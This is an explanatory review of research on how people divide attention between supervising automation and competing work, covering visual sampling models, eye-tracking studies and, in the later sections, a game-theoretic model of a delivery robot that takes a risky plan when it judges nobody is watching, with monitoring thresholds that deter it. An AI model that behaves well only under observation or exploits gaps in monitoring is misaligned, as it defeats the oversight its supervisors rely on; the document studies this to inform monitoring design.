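# How people divide attention between supervising automation and other work

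## Watching an automated system while having other work to do

People who supervise automated systems usually have other work to do. A pilot with the autopilot engaged still talks to air traffic control, and a programmer who has handed one job to a software agent starts on the next. Watching the machine takes time away from that other work. Researchers in engineering, psychology and robotics have studied how people divide their time, how they should divide it, and what they miss.

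Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, asked 32 graduate students to imagine being responsible for a robotics department's delivery robot for an hour, and to say how they would split that time between watching it and grading exam papers for pay. The robot had to bring an employee a coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. It could make two trips down a long corridor, or save a trip by carrying both on one tray and risk soaking the parcel. A student who saw it load the tray could stop it. Watching for the whole hour would keep the parcel dry but earn nothing from grading, while grading throughout would earn the most but leave the student responsible for whatever the robot did in the meantime.

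### The terms

Engineers call the student's side of this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describe it as "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled". In a stricter sense of the term, a computer measures and corrects the process by itself, as a thermostat does for a room, while the person sets the goals and makes occasional adjustments. Sheridan, in *Automation*, splits the job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, wrote in 1983 that automation leaves the operator two kinds of task, monitoring and taking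 over. Of the two, only monitoring takes up time when nothing goes wrong.

The supervisor is the person who is responsible for what the automated system does and can watch it and step in. The competing task is the work the supervisor could do instead of watching, often for pay or points. The monitoring share is the fraction of the available time the supervisor spends watching, so a supervisor who watches for twenty minutes of an hour has a monitoring share of one third.

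The student might spend that third watching for twenty minutes at a stretch, or for twenty seconds in every minute. The second pattern is sampling, which means looking at a source of information from time to time instead of continuously. Supervisors of large systems have little choice but to sample. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, treats the human operator as a single channel because sharp vision covers only a small area and the edge of the visual field gives useful information only about how fast something is changing. A person reading one instrument can therefore miss a critical event on another. A blurred or noisy display makes this more likely because the operator has to look at it for longer or more often.

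Reliability is the proportion of cases the automation handles correctly. A robot that delivers 19 out of 20 orders undamaged has a reliability of 95 per cent, but the supervisor can't tell from this figure which order will be damaged.

Trust is harder to define because researchers use the word for several things. Here it means willingness to depend on a system when its failure would cause harm, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. This is close to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust between people, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, call the most widely used. Lee and See prefer to treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Trust Us* proposes that people weigh this attitude against the risk they perceive, and that the result is their willingness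 to depend on the system.

Some game theorists equate trust with checking less. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), for example, trusting someone means no longer needing to check on them all the time. This definition is practical because an observer can count checks without asking anyone how they feel, and it applies to software agents as well as people. But it makes "people who trust a system check it less" true by definition, when an experimenter might want to test that claim. Lee and See object that behaviour has other causes, such as workload and self-confidence. For example, a student may think poorly of the robot but still leave it unchecked because the grading pays well.

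There is evidence that how closely people monitor automation can differ from how much they trust it. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put people in a driving simulator with a car that mostly drove itself, and made the automation fail on the third drive. Monitoring rose as soon as the failure began and fell as soon as it ended. Reported trust also dropped at once but took time to recover, so a researcher who measured trust only by monitoring would have concluded too early that it was back to normal.

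### From radar rooms to software agents

Research on long watches goes back to the Second World War and Norman Mackworth's studies of radar operators, which Sharpe (*The Sustained Attention Paradox*, 2025) treats as the foundation of the field. Design research in the same period concentrated on displays and controls, and later on how person and machine behave as one coupled system. By February 1983, when Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop met in Florida, computers were running much of the process in power plants and modern aircraft. The nine experts at the workshop found the existing models inadequate for a person who oversees a computer.

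Accidents sustained interest in the subject. Lee and See describe one in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Robots that make their own plans, like the one in the paper-grading study, created a new version of the problem, and AI software has created another. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model users who deal repeatedly with an AI developer and must spend effort each time they check. Checking could mean verifying a language model's answer or finding out how regulators audited a product. Although these users don't watch a screen for hours, they face the same choice as the student, because skipping a check saves effort but risks harm from an unnoticed failure.

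### Allocation, detection and drift

Writing on this subject often confuses allocation, which is how much time a person chooses to spend watching, with detection, which is how well the person notices failures while watching. Allocation should depend on the rewards of the competing task and the consequences of missing a failure. Detection depends on how visible the fault is, how well the person knows the system and how alert the person is at the time. Higher penalties for missed failures may therefore persuade someone to look up more often without making a faint fault any easier to see, and a clearer display does not help while the person is looking at other work.

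During a single watch, people tend to detect fewer rare signals as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. From one trial to the next, they learn from results and adjust how much they watch. They also get better at dividing their looks among instruments. Moray describes beginners who check a panel of instruments in clockwise order. After several hours of practice, they look at each instrument about as often as its rate of change requires, and they are less aware of their eye movements.

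Withdrawal from a supervisory task is easy to mistake for a loss of vigilance during it. Suppose a supervisor catches nine of a robot's failures out of ten early in a session and six out of ten near the end. The supervisor may have been looking less by then, having decided that the robot was mostly fine, or may have been looking just as much but taking in less. The counts are the same in both cases. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* treats the two as separate states with different signs in eye movements.

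### What the measures record

The simplest way to learn how people divide their attention is to ask them. Sengupta and colleagues asked participants to state their minutes in advance, which clearly records a decision. But most participants finished all five simulated hours within five minutes, so none of them spent a real hour with a dull robot and a pile of papers. A stated allocation doesn't show whether the person would keep to it, or when in the hour they would watch the robot. People also report their own looking imperfectly. Moray cites work by John Senders in which pilots' eye movements agreed well with a mathematical rule for sampling, but less well with the pilots' own accounts. Sheridan wanted researchers to follow what people actually do throughout the day, rather than what they say they do.

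Experimenters can instead record whether participants choose to monitor. In *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) ran a web-based study in which a person supervised a robot worker, and used the results to estimate how likely someone with a given level of trust is to monitor. Unlike a forecast, such a choice is something the participant actually did. But it is little guide to how well the participant then watches, because someone who clicks on "monitor" may start thinking about something else.

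Gaze recordings measure watching more directly. According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, researchers mainly record how often and for how long a person looks at the part of the scene that shows the automation or its results. People may look at something rarely but for a long time. Moray and a colleague recorded radar operators' gaze once a second and found that they hardly ever looked at an information board called the "tote", but when they did, there was a 69 per cent chance that they would still be looking at it a second later. Moray's explanation is that the board held a lot of information and was hard to read. A long look may therefore reflect a hard-to-read display rather than worry about the system. Gaze data can also be incomplete, as in the driving study *Adaptive automation*, where the eye tracker sometimes lost the driver's eyes, more often with some drivers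 than with others.

Even a perfect eye tracker would record only where people looked, and people can look at something without seeing it. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) opens with familiar examples, such as car keys on a cluttered desk or a motorcycle at an intersection. Experience reduces such misses but does not eliminate them. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a study by Simons and Schlosser that simulated a traffic stop with a gun in view on the car's dashboard. About 58 per cent of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice the gun.

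Counting detected failures measures what the owner of the parcel cares about. But good automation seldom fails, so a realistic session may contain one failure or none, and the score then depends largely on luck. Adding failures makes the automation less reliable, which gives participants a reason to watch it more. The count also mixes how people allocate their attention with how well they detect failures, as the example of the fading supervisor showed.

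Performance on the competing task, such as the number of papers graded, indirectly indicates how much attention the watching took. A grader may also be slow because of tiredness or papers that are hard to read. Performance also depends heavily on how the experimenter sets the rewards. In *Adaptive automation*, the drives lasted 350 seconds on an easy track with no other traffic. Drivers received a score for the secondary task and no penalty for crossing a lane line, and the researchers acknowledged that this may have drawn more attention to the secondary task than it would get on a real road. The same concern applies to most laboratory work on this topic. Moray quotes the engineer Jens Rasmussen's complaint that laboratory payoffs are artificial and small, whereas the gains and losses in real control rooms may be enormous.

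### Why a missed failure does not prove too little watching

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot makes twenty deliveries in an hour, one every three minutes. Five carry coffee and a parcel on the same tray, and each of these has a one-in-five chance of going wrong. The other fifteen carry only coffee, and each has a one-in-fifty chance of going wrong. Watching a delivery costs the student $1 in grading pay. A missed failure costs $10, while a noticed one costs nothing because the student has time to stop the robot. While watching, the student notices nine out of ten failures.

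Watching a delivery costs $1. It saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × $10 = $1.80 on a shared-tray delivery, but only 0.02 × 0.9 × $10 = $0.18 on a coffee-only one. The best plan is therefore to watch the five shared-tray deliveries and grade during the rest, which gives a monitoring share of 25 per cent.

| Plan | Grading pay lost per hour | Failures missed per hour, on average | Cost of missed failures | Total cost |
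|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never watch | $0 | 1.3 | $13.00 | $13.00 |
| Watch the five shared-tray deliveries | $5 | 0.4 | $4.00 | $9.00 |
| Watch everything | $20 | 0.13 | $1.30 | $21.30 |

A student who follows the best plan exactly will still miss at least one failure in about one hour out of three. Some of those misses happen during shared-tray deliveries that the student was watching, and the others happen during coffee-only deliveries, while the student was grading, as the plan recommends. A student who never looks up will get through about one hour in four without any failure occurring, so a single hour can easily make the careful student look worse than one who never looks up.

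This matters for automation complacency, a disputed diagnosis that means watching automation less than a stated standard requires and missing failures as a result. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, but in those conditions doing the other work means missing some failures. To tell complacency from such misses, an investigator needs to know how much watching would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* first derives the best sampling strategy for a flight simulation, then compares it with what participants did. The invented example made that first step easy by supplying every probability and loss. A real supervisor has to estimate them, often while the robot is already moving.

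## Models of how often a supervisor should look

In the 1950s John Senders, whose work on pilots' eye movements Moray cites, began applying a theorem about transmitting signals to people watching dials. Most later models of monitoring built on this work.

### Two looks per cycle

The movement of a needle on a dial is a sum of smooth waves, some slow and some fast. Its bandwidth, W, is the frequency of the fastest wave, in cycles per second (hertz). According to the sampling theorem, at least 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to redraw the whole movement. With only one reading per cycle, each reading could catch the wave at the same height, and the needle would seem not to move. A supervisor therefore needs to look every five seconds at a dial whose fastest wave takes ten seconds (a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz), and every second at a dial that changes five times as fast.

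*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a 1966 report for NASA by Senders, Elkind and colleagues, also gives a formula for how long each look should last: K log₂(A/E) + C seconds. A is the typical size of the needle's movements and E is the error the observer can tolerate, so the logarithm is the amount of information in a reading, in bits. K is the time a person needs per bit, and C is the time needed to move the eyes. Suppose K is 0.2 seconds, C is 0.1 seconds and the movements are four times the tolerable error. Each look then takes half a second, and a dial with a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz takes up a tenth of the observer's time. A designer can add up these fractions for all the instruments on a panel to see whether the observer has time for another.

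A look at an aircraft-style dial takes about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement. That allows 2.5 looks per second, enough to monitor a set of dials whose bandwidths add up to 1.25 hertz.

### The dial experiments

In Senders's first published test, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a limit. Their looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44 rather than the predicted 2.

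The NASA experiment used six slower dials, with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz. The bandwidths added up to 1.20 hertz, close to a full load. Five high-school students practised for ten hours before a film camera recorded their eyes at 12 frames per second. The camera ran too fast for one student and a dial failed for another, so the main results come from three people.

On film, two looks in a row at the same dial appear as one long look, so some looks go uncounted. Senders and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people choose each dial at random, with a probability proportional to how often it needs a look. The table compares the corrected prediction with what the three students did.

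| Bandwidth (hertz) | Looks per second under the 2W rule | Separate looks per second the film should show | Separate looks per second it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The students looked more often at faster dials, but the differences were smaller than the rule requires. They looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as required and at the fastest one slightly less often than required. With the hidden looks added back, the slope was 1.34.

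Senders and colleagues suggest several reasons. Their signals were sums of sine waves and may have been easier to predict than truly random ones. The needles may not all have swung equally widely. Under the rule, the slowest dial needs a look only about every 17 seconds, and by then an observer may have forgotten the last reading. People may also read a needle's speed as well as its position. An observer who gets both from each look needs only W looks per second, half as many as the rule requires.

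A more basic difficulty, which the report acknowledges, is that the students only had to notice when a needle passed a limit, as most real supervisors do, rather than reconstruct its movements. For that task, the time of the next look should depend on the last reading. A supervisor should look again sooner if the needle was close to the limit than if it was at its average position.

The report gives a formula for this too. Let Y be the last reading, measured from the average, and L the limit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the needle's position and ρ the correlation between its position now and its position after a given wait. As the wait lengthens, ρ falls towards zero and the old reading becomes less informative. The observer should look again when

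ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L,

where n reflects the risk the observer will accept. Take a limit 1.6 standard deviations from the average, an acceptable risk of about 2 per cent (n = 2), and a correlation that decays exponentially, to 37 per cent after ten seconds. If the needle was at its average, the next look can wait about five seconds. If it was halfway to the limit, the next look is due in about one. Nobody could check whether people behave like this in the 1960s, because the equipment did not record the needles and the eyes together.

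### The Delft replication

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter made that recording at Delft University of Technology for *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018). They showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six moving dials, with the same bandwidths as in the NASA experiment. The students pressed the space bar whenever a needle crossed a threshold, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second.

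The overall pattern closely matched the old one. Senders's 1983 thesis, which pooled four experiments with six dials, gave a slope of 0.61. The Delft students' slope was 0.61 in their first video and 0.68 in their last. These slopes are much lower than the earlier 1.34, mostly because neither study adds back the hidden looks. Without that correction, the three NASA students' slope would also be about 0.64. When looks are counted this way, the 2W rule predicts a slope of about 1.2 for these dials, so people responded to bandwidth roughly half as strongly as the rule requires.

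Senders thought that only experienced observers would follow his theory. Moray likewise attributes the match between how often people look at a dial and its bandwidth to an unconscious model of each dial, built up over hours of practice. But the Delft students had practised for only 20 seconds on a single dial, too little to learn much about six bandwidths, and they still behaved much like Senders's trained observers.

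They could, however, react to the needles. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its needle was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving needles. When a normally slow dial happened to move quickly, it drew about as many looks as a fast one. Eisma and colleagues conclude that people notice movement at the edge of their vision and then turn to it. This is a form of conditional sampling, but not quite the kind in the NASA formula, because a fast needle drew looks whether it was approaching the threshold or leaving it. An observer who was calculating risks would care more about a needle approaching the threshold.

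Layout also affected the slope. With the fastest dials in the middle of the panel, the slope was 1.00, not far from the 1.2 that the rule predicts. With the fastest dials in the corners, the layout that required the most eye movement, it was 0.44, and students looked at the slowest dial twice as often as when the fastest dials were in the middle. The slope did not fall steadily as layouts required more eye movement, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

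The students pressed the bar within half a second of only 48 per cent of crossings in the first video and 51 per cent in the last. On the slowest dial they caught 31 per cent, although people look at slow dials more than they should under the rule.

### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

These departures fit a broader account that the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues proposed in 2003. In this account, salience, expectancy and value make a person more likely to look at something, and effort makes a look less likely. Salience is how much the thing stands out. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to change there, which reflects Senders's bandwidth. Value is how much it matters to see the change, and effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it.

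Expectancy and value are hard to separate outside the laboratory. In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded how 40 pilots looked at their instruments during landings, and used the number of looks at each instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the instruments pilots looked at most might have had needles that moved faster. Nobody could check this, because Fitts's team had not recorded what the instruments showed.

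The Delft experiment supports the parts about salience, effort and expectancy, but it did not test value, because every dial had the same value. An earlier thesis by Michael Fleetwood, summarised by Eisma and colleagues, did test it. In three experiments with five participants each, he varied the points people earned for catching a crossing and the delay before they could see a new dial. Both affected how long people looked. Eisma and colleagues also point out a weakness in the account: fast dials stand out, so salience and expectancy overlap. They organised their results under salience, effort and expectancy, but did not test whether the account predicts looking better than rival models.

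The account describes where people look, which may differ from where they should look. For example, a robot that flashes its lights while working normally is more salient than one that has quietly stopped, even though the stopped one needs the supervisor's attention more.

### When looking has a cost

The 2W rule doesn't account for reasons to look less often than the signal requires. For a supervisor with papers to grade, each look at the robot takes time away from grading, and slightly out-of-date information about the robot may be good enough.

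*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for choosing the interval between looks that brings the highest payoff when the supervisor resets the controls after each look. The procedure calculates, before a look, how much the information is likely to be worth on average. A reading is most useful when fresh, and its value fades until the supervisor's best guess is just the long-run average, as if the look had never happened. Each look also reduces the payoff. Waiting longer spreads that loss over more minutes but leaves the supervisor relying on staler information, and the best interval balances the two.

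Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested people against this kind of standard. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to take a new reading. Their score combined a penalty for taking readings with the squared error of their predictions. They fell short of the best strategy in several consistent ways. For example, they were reluctant to wait long between readings, even when waiting was best. The students who kept checking the slowest dial also looked too often.

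Moray proposes weighing a look against what the supervisor might miss elsewhere in the meantime, rather than against a financial cost. Looking at one display then becomes harder to justify when another is likely to need attention. Jaime Carbonell used a similar idea in a 1966 model that treats instruments as a queue for the observer's attention. The observer always looks next at the instrument with the highest risk, meaning the chance that it has passed its limit multiplied by the loss if it has. That chance grows with the time since the last look.

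### A square-root rule

For one robot and one competing task, the balance is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the delivery robot sometimes gets stuck in the corridor and stays there until the student notices. The student looks every T minutes. Let c be the loss from one look, r the number of failures per minute, and d the loss from each minute that a failure goes unnoticed.

One look every T minutes costs c/T per minute.

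Failures happen r times a minute and are equally likely at any point between two looks. On average, each one lasts T/2 minutes before the student sees it and causes a loss of dT/2, so unnoticed failures cause a loss of rdT/2 per minute.

The total cost per minute is

c/T + rdT/2.

The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. To find the lowest total, set the derivative with respect to T to zero: −c/T² + rd/2 = 0. This gives

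T = √(2c/(rd)).

The numbers in this example are invented. The student earns $20 an hour from grading and each look takes three minutes, so c is $1. The robot gets stuck once every 100 minutes on average, so r is 0.01, and each minute stuck costs $2. The best interval is √(2 × 1/(0.01 × 2)) = √100 = 10 minutes, and the monitoring share is 30 per cent.

| Minutes between looks | Cost of looking, per minute | Cost of unnoticed failures, per minute | Total |
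|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| 10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 20 | $0.05 | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| 32 | $0.03 | $0.32 | $0.35 |

A supervisor doesn't have to get the interval exactly right, because looking twice as often as the rule recommends, or half as often, raises the total by only a quarter.

If the robot fails a tenth as often, the best interval between looks is √1000, or about 32 minutes. The student should look only about a third as often, and the monitoring share falls to about 9 per cent. But each failure goes unnoticed for 16 minutes on average instead of 5. Taking a long time to notice a failure in a very reliable system is therefore weak evidence of complacency.

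Higher pay for grading raises c, because the same three minutes are worth more. At $40 an hour, c is $2 and the best interval is about 14 minutes. At $80, it is 20 minutes. Pay must therefore quadruple to halve the number of looks. More expensive failures shorten the interval. At $20 an hour, if each minute stuck costs $8 instead of $2, the student should look every five minutes instead of every ten.

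Under Senders's rule, a supervisor should look 16 times as often at a signal that changes 16 times as fast, while under a square-root rule, 16 times as many failures justify only four times as many looks. The fastest dial in the NASA experiment had 16 times the bandwidth of the slowest, and with the hidden looks added back, the students looked at it 3.7 times as often. The closeness to the square-root rule may be a coincidence, since the dials in between fit it less well and a needle can cross a limit and return before anyone looks. But the students were near full load, so each look at one dial took the place of a look at another.

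### What the models assume

The square-root rule assumes that harm builds up for as long as a failure lasts. If the harm happens all at once, as when coffee soaks a parcel, looking afterwards prevents none of it, so the student has to be watching at the moment of risk. The rule also assumes that failures are equally likely at all times, but the student should look when the robot is loading both items on one tray, even if the next scheduled look is later.

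Supervisors seldom know the failure rate. A moderate error in estimating it does little damage. A student who thinks failures are ten times rarer than they are, and so looks every 32 minutes instead of every 10, loses 74 per cent more than necessary. Treating a rare failure as impossible is more dangerous, because when r is set to zero the best plan is never to look. Supervisors can easily come to believe this from experience, since a robot that fails on average once in 1,000 minutes will get through about three eight-hour days in five without a failure. Moray warns that supervisors may stop looking at a source altogether if looking at it never proves useful.

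People can quickly stop looking at an instrument that has stopped moving. In the NASA experiment, the student did not know that one dial had failed. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth, and divided the looks she saved fairly evenly among the other five dials. The people who looked too often at slow signals were watching things that moved, so they may not be as cautious with a robot that does the same thing correctly all day.

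The rule also assumes that one look is enough to reveal a failure. If each look has only a 50% chance of revealing it, failures last longer and the best interval in the example shortens from 10 minutes to just under 6. This shorter interval is best only if each new look has the same chance of revealing a failure that earlier looks missed. A student who doesn't know what a stuck robot looks like will gain nothing from looking more often.

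Switching between tasks also takes time. If the student needs another three minutes to get back into a half-graded paper, each look costs $2 in total, and the best interval is again 14 minutes. The square-root formula still works if c includes the cost of those minutes. Senders's calculation of how many instruments a person can handle is less reliable here, because it allows for eye movements but not for picking up an interrupted train of thought. His theory was also meant for observers working near their limit, and someone supervising one quiet robot may be well below it. Moray reports that a researcher named Hamilton did not find the predicted pattern in a closely related task, and suggested that people with attention to spare follow conscious strategies of their own.

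Finally, all these models assume that watching does not affect the failure rate. That is true of dials, but employees may act differently when watched, and so may a robot that plans around its supervisor. Looks can then prevent failures as well as reveal them. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* analyses this situation for inspections meant mainly to deter. The failure rate r then depends on T, and a fixed interval may be a poor choice because the employee or robot can predict when nobody will be looking.

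## A model of a robot that takes risks when nobody is watching

A robot that plans around its supervisor may behave well only while somebody is watching. Sengupta and colleagues modelled such a robot as a player in a game, and used the result to judge how well the students in their paper-grading study divided the hour. The journal version, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2025), appeared six years later. The model gives the smallest share of time the supervisor can spend monitoring and still make playing safe the better choice for the robot. In the coffee-and-parcel example this is about 20 minutes an hour, but the figure depends heavily on a few assumptions.

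### Why the robot might take the risk

The robot in the model could be working for any of several supervisors, who disagree about what is safe. It has information about all their views but not about which of them is supervising it today. The safe plan is to carry the coffee and the parcel down the corridor in two separate trips, which all the supervisors would accept. Carrying both on one tray is shorter but riskier, and only some of them would accept it.

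The robot "prefers" a plan only in the sense that its software calculates a lower expected cost for it, so none of this requires bad motives. Sengupta and colleagues assume that the robot will take the risky plan "if it can get away with it", since it may have other jobs waiting. They also assume that it is honest, so it never shows the supervisor one plan and carries out another.

Zahedi (2023), in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, gives the example of a self-driving car working for a ride-sharing service. The car's supervisor expects it to take the shortest route, but a passenger may want to avoid hills, so the car can depart from the supervisor's wishes just by serving the passenger.

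In the off-switch game, an earlier and more optimistic model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. But the robot's only goal is to serve that one person, and Sengupta and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when a company rents out the robot or several supervisors share it. Uncertainty gives their robot a reason to try the risky plan, because the current supervisor may not mind.

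One objection is that the supervisor could just tell the robot to make two trips. Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, in *Game-theoretic Model of Trust to Infer Human's Observation Strategy of Robot Behavior*, reply that instructions from different people may conflict, and that the robot would need a way to report the conflict and explain its choice. That is a fair answer for the ride-sharing car, but it is less convincing for the parcel, where one instruction would be enough.

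### The payoffs

The robot chooses a plan. The supervisor either checks the plan before the robot starts, watches the robot carry it out, or does neither. The table gives the payoffs when the supervisor would reject the shared tray. Every payoff is a loss, so the number closest to zero is best.

| | Supervisor checks the plan | Supervisor watches the execution | Supervisor does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
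| Robot's payoff, safe plan | −17.80 | −17.80 | −17.80 |
| Robot's payoff, risky plan | −23.54 | −26.54 | −13.54 |
| Supervisor's payoff, safe plan | −0.95 | −8.00 | 0 |
| Supervisor's payoff, risky plan | −1.835 | −9.50 | −20.00 |

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2019), in *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior*, add the cost of finding each plan to the cost of carrying it out. A standard planning program put the cost of carrying out the safe plan at 14 and the risky one at 10. It took 0.19 seconds to find the safe plan and 0.177 seconds to find the risky one, and the researchers scaled these times up to costs of 3.8 and 3.54. The totals are 17.80 for the safe plan and 13.54 for the risky one.

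If the supervisor rejects the risky plan, the robot receives a penalty of 20 for failing to deliver. A supervisor who checks the plan stops the robot before it moves, so it loses the 20 plus the 3.54 it spent on planning. A supervisor who watches the execution stops the robot when it loads the tray, after it has also spent 3 on moving around.

The supervisor's largest penalty is 20, for grading papers while the robot ruins the parcel. Watching a whole safe delivery carries a penalty of 8. Checking the safe plan carries a penalty of 0.95, which the researchers based on how long the computer took to produce the plan.

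### Why no fixed pair of choices lasts

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is a pure-strategy equilibrium if no player chooses at random.

When the supervisor would reject the tray, this game has no pair of fixed choices that both players would stick with. If the robot always takes the safe plan, the supervisor does best to grade papers, losing 0 instead of 0.95 or 8. But if the supervisor always grades, the robot does better with the risky plan, with a payoff of −13.54 instead of −17.80. If the robot always takes the risky plan, the supervisor does best to check plans, losing 1.835 instead of 20. If the supervisor always checks plans, the robot does better to return to the safe plan, and the cycle repeats.

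With a supervisor who accepts the tray, the robot takes the risky plan, the supervisor grades papers, and neither can do better.

### The trust boundary

The supervisor can break the cycle by checking on the robot at random, with fixed probabilities. Sengupta and colleagues compare this to parents who are out for the evening but might come back, so their children study instead of watching television.

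Let q<sub>E</sub> be the chance that the supervisor watches the execution and q<sub>N</sub> the chance that the supervisor does neither. The chance of a plan check is whatever remains, 1 − q<sub>E</sub> − q<sub>N</sub>. On average, the risky plan brings the robot

−23.54(1 − q<sub>E</sub> − q<sub>N</sub>) − 26.54q<sub>E</sub> − 13.54q<sub>N</sub> = −23.54 − 3q<sub>E</sub> + 10q<sub>N</sub>.

The safe plan always brings −17.80. It is the better choice when −17.80 is greater than this average, which means

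10q<sub>N</sub> − 3q<sub>E</sub> < 5.74.

The robot is indifferent between the plans where the two sides are equal, and these points form the trust boundary. "Trust" here means not checking, as it does in game theory.

The condition is easier to interpret in terms of the chance of a plan check, q<sub>P</sub>:

10q<sub>P</sub> + 13q<sub>E</sub> > 4.26.

The right-hand side is what the robot saves by taking the risky plan when nobody looks (17.80 − 13.54). The left-hand side is what it can expect to lose because somebody might look. A plan check makes the risky plan 10 points worse for the robot, and watching the execution makes it 13 points worse. A passenger without a ticket faces the same calculation, weighing the fare saved against the chance of a fine.

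If the supervisor can only watch the execution, q<sub>P</sub> is zero and q<sub>E</sub> must exceed 4.26/13, or about 0.327. Treated as a share of time, that is just under 20 minutes an hour.

### A cliff at twenty minutes

This table shows what happens on either side of the boundary. Its figures do not appear in the papers, but they follow from the published payoffs by simple arithmetic.

| Minutes of watching per hour | Robot's average payoff from the risky plan | Plan the robot chooses | Supervisor's average cost |
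|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.54 | Risky | 20.0 |
| 10 | −15.71 | Risky | 18.3 |
| 19 | −17.66 | Risky | 16.7 |
| 20 | −17.87 | Safe | 2.7 |
| 30 | −20.04 | Safe | 4.0 |
| 60 | −26.54 | Safe | 8.0 |

Under the square-root rule for a robot that gets stuck at random, looking half or twice as often as recommended raised the total cost by only a quarter. In this model, watching for one minute too little multiplies the cost by six, while watching for ten minutes too long raises it by about half. A supervisor who is unsure where the boundary is should therefore watch more than the model recommends.

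Under the square-root rule, better pay for grading means fewer looks. In this game, however, the boundary depends only on the robot's payoffs, so a student whose grading pay doubles should still watch for 20 minutes. The student would do better to give up and let the robot ruin the parcel only if watching a delivery meant losing more than about 61 points, instead of 8.

The result depends most on the robot's penalty for failing to deliver, which the researchers set at 20, twice the cost of carrying out the risky plan. With a penalty of 40, the student would need to watch for less than 8 minutes an hour. With a penalty of 10, the robot would take the risky plan even if the student watched constantly, because it would lose 16.54 when stopped and 17.80 by choosing the safe plan.

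The model also assumes that a student who is watching always notices the shared tray. If the student notices it nine times out of ten, the required time rises to 22 minutes. A student who notices it less than about a third of the time can't deter the robot.

A more serious problem is that the calculation leaves out the uncertainty that motivates the model. The model assumes the robot does not know whether its supervisor would reject the tray, and the papers put the chance of that at one half. But the boundary uses only the payoffs for a supervisor who certainly would, so the 20-minute figure is right only for a robot that has learned or assumes that its supervisor is strict. If the robot averages over both kinds of supervisor, watching makes the risky plan only 6.5 points worse on average instead of 13. The required share of time spent watching then doubles to about 0.655, or 39 minutes an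 hour. If more than about two-thirds of possible supervisors would accept the tray, even constant watching by a strict one fails to deter the robot.

### Checking the plan is cheaper

Zahedi and colleagues place the strategy with the highest payoff for the supervisor somewhere on the trust boundary. They don't work out where, but their payoffs are enough to find it. Checking a plan gives the supervisor a higher payoff than watching the execution, whichever plan the robot chose and whether or not the supervisor would accept the tray.

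A supervisor who relies on plan checks alone needs 10q<sub>P</sub> > 4.26, which means checking about 43 per cent of plans. The figure for watching is lower, at 33 per cent, because the robot loses slightly less when a check leads to a rejection. But the supervisor loses only 0.95 points per check, or an average of 0.4 points per delivery, compared with 2.6 for watching. Mixing the two does not help, because each point the supervisor loses to plan checks lowers the value of the risky plan by about 10.5 points, while each point lost to watching lowers it by only 1.6.

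The study's participants did not have this option, because the researchers combined checking and watching into a single "monitor the robot" choice to keep the task simple.

The time needed to check a plan is the least reliable number in the model, because it is based on a computer's planning time, which is a poor guide to how long a person needs to read the plan. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on this number. Checking plans still takes less time in total as long as one check takes less than about three-quarters as long as watching a delivery.

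Plan checks depend on the robot's honesty. If the robot could show the two-trip plan and then load everything onto one tray, checking the plan would be useless. Plan checks also don't reveal accidents that happen on the way. A supervisor who doubts the robot's honesty may have good reason to watch the tray, even though that takes more attention.

### The same problem in inspection games

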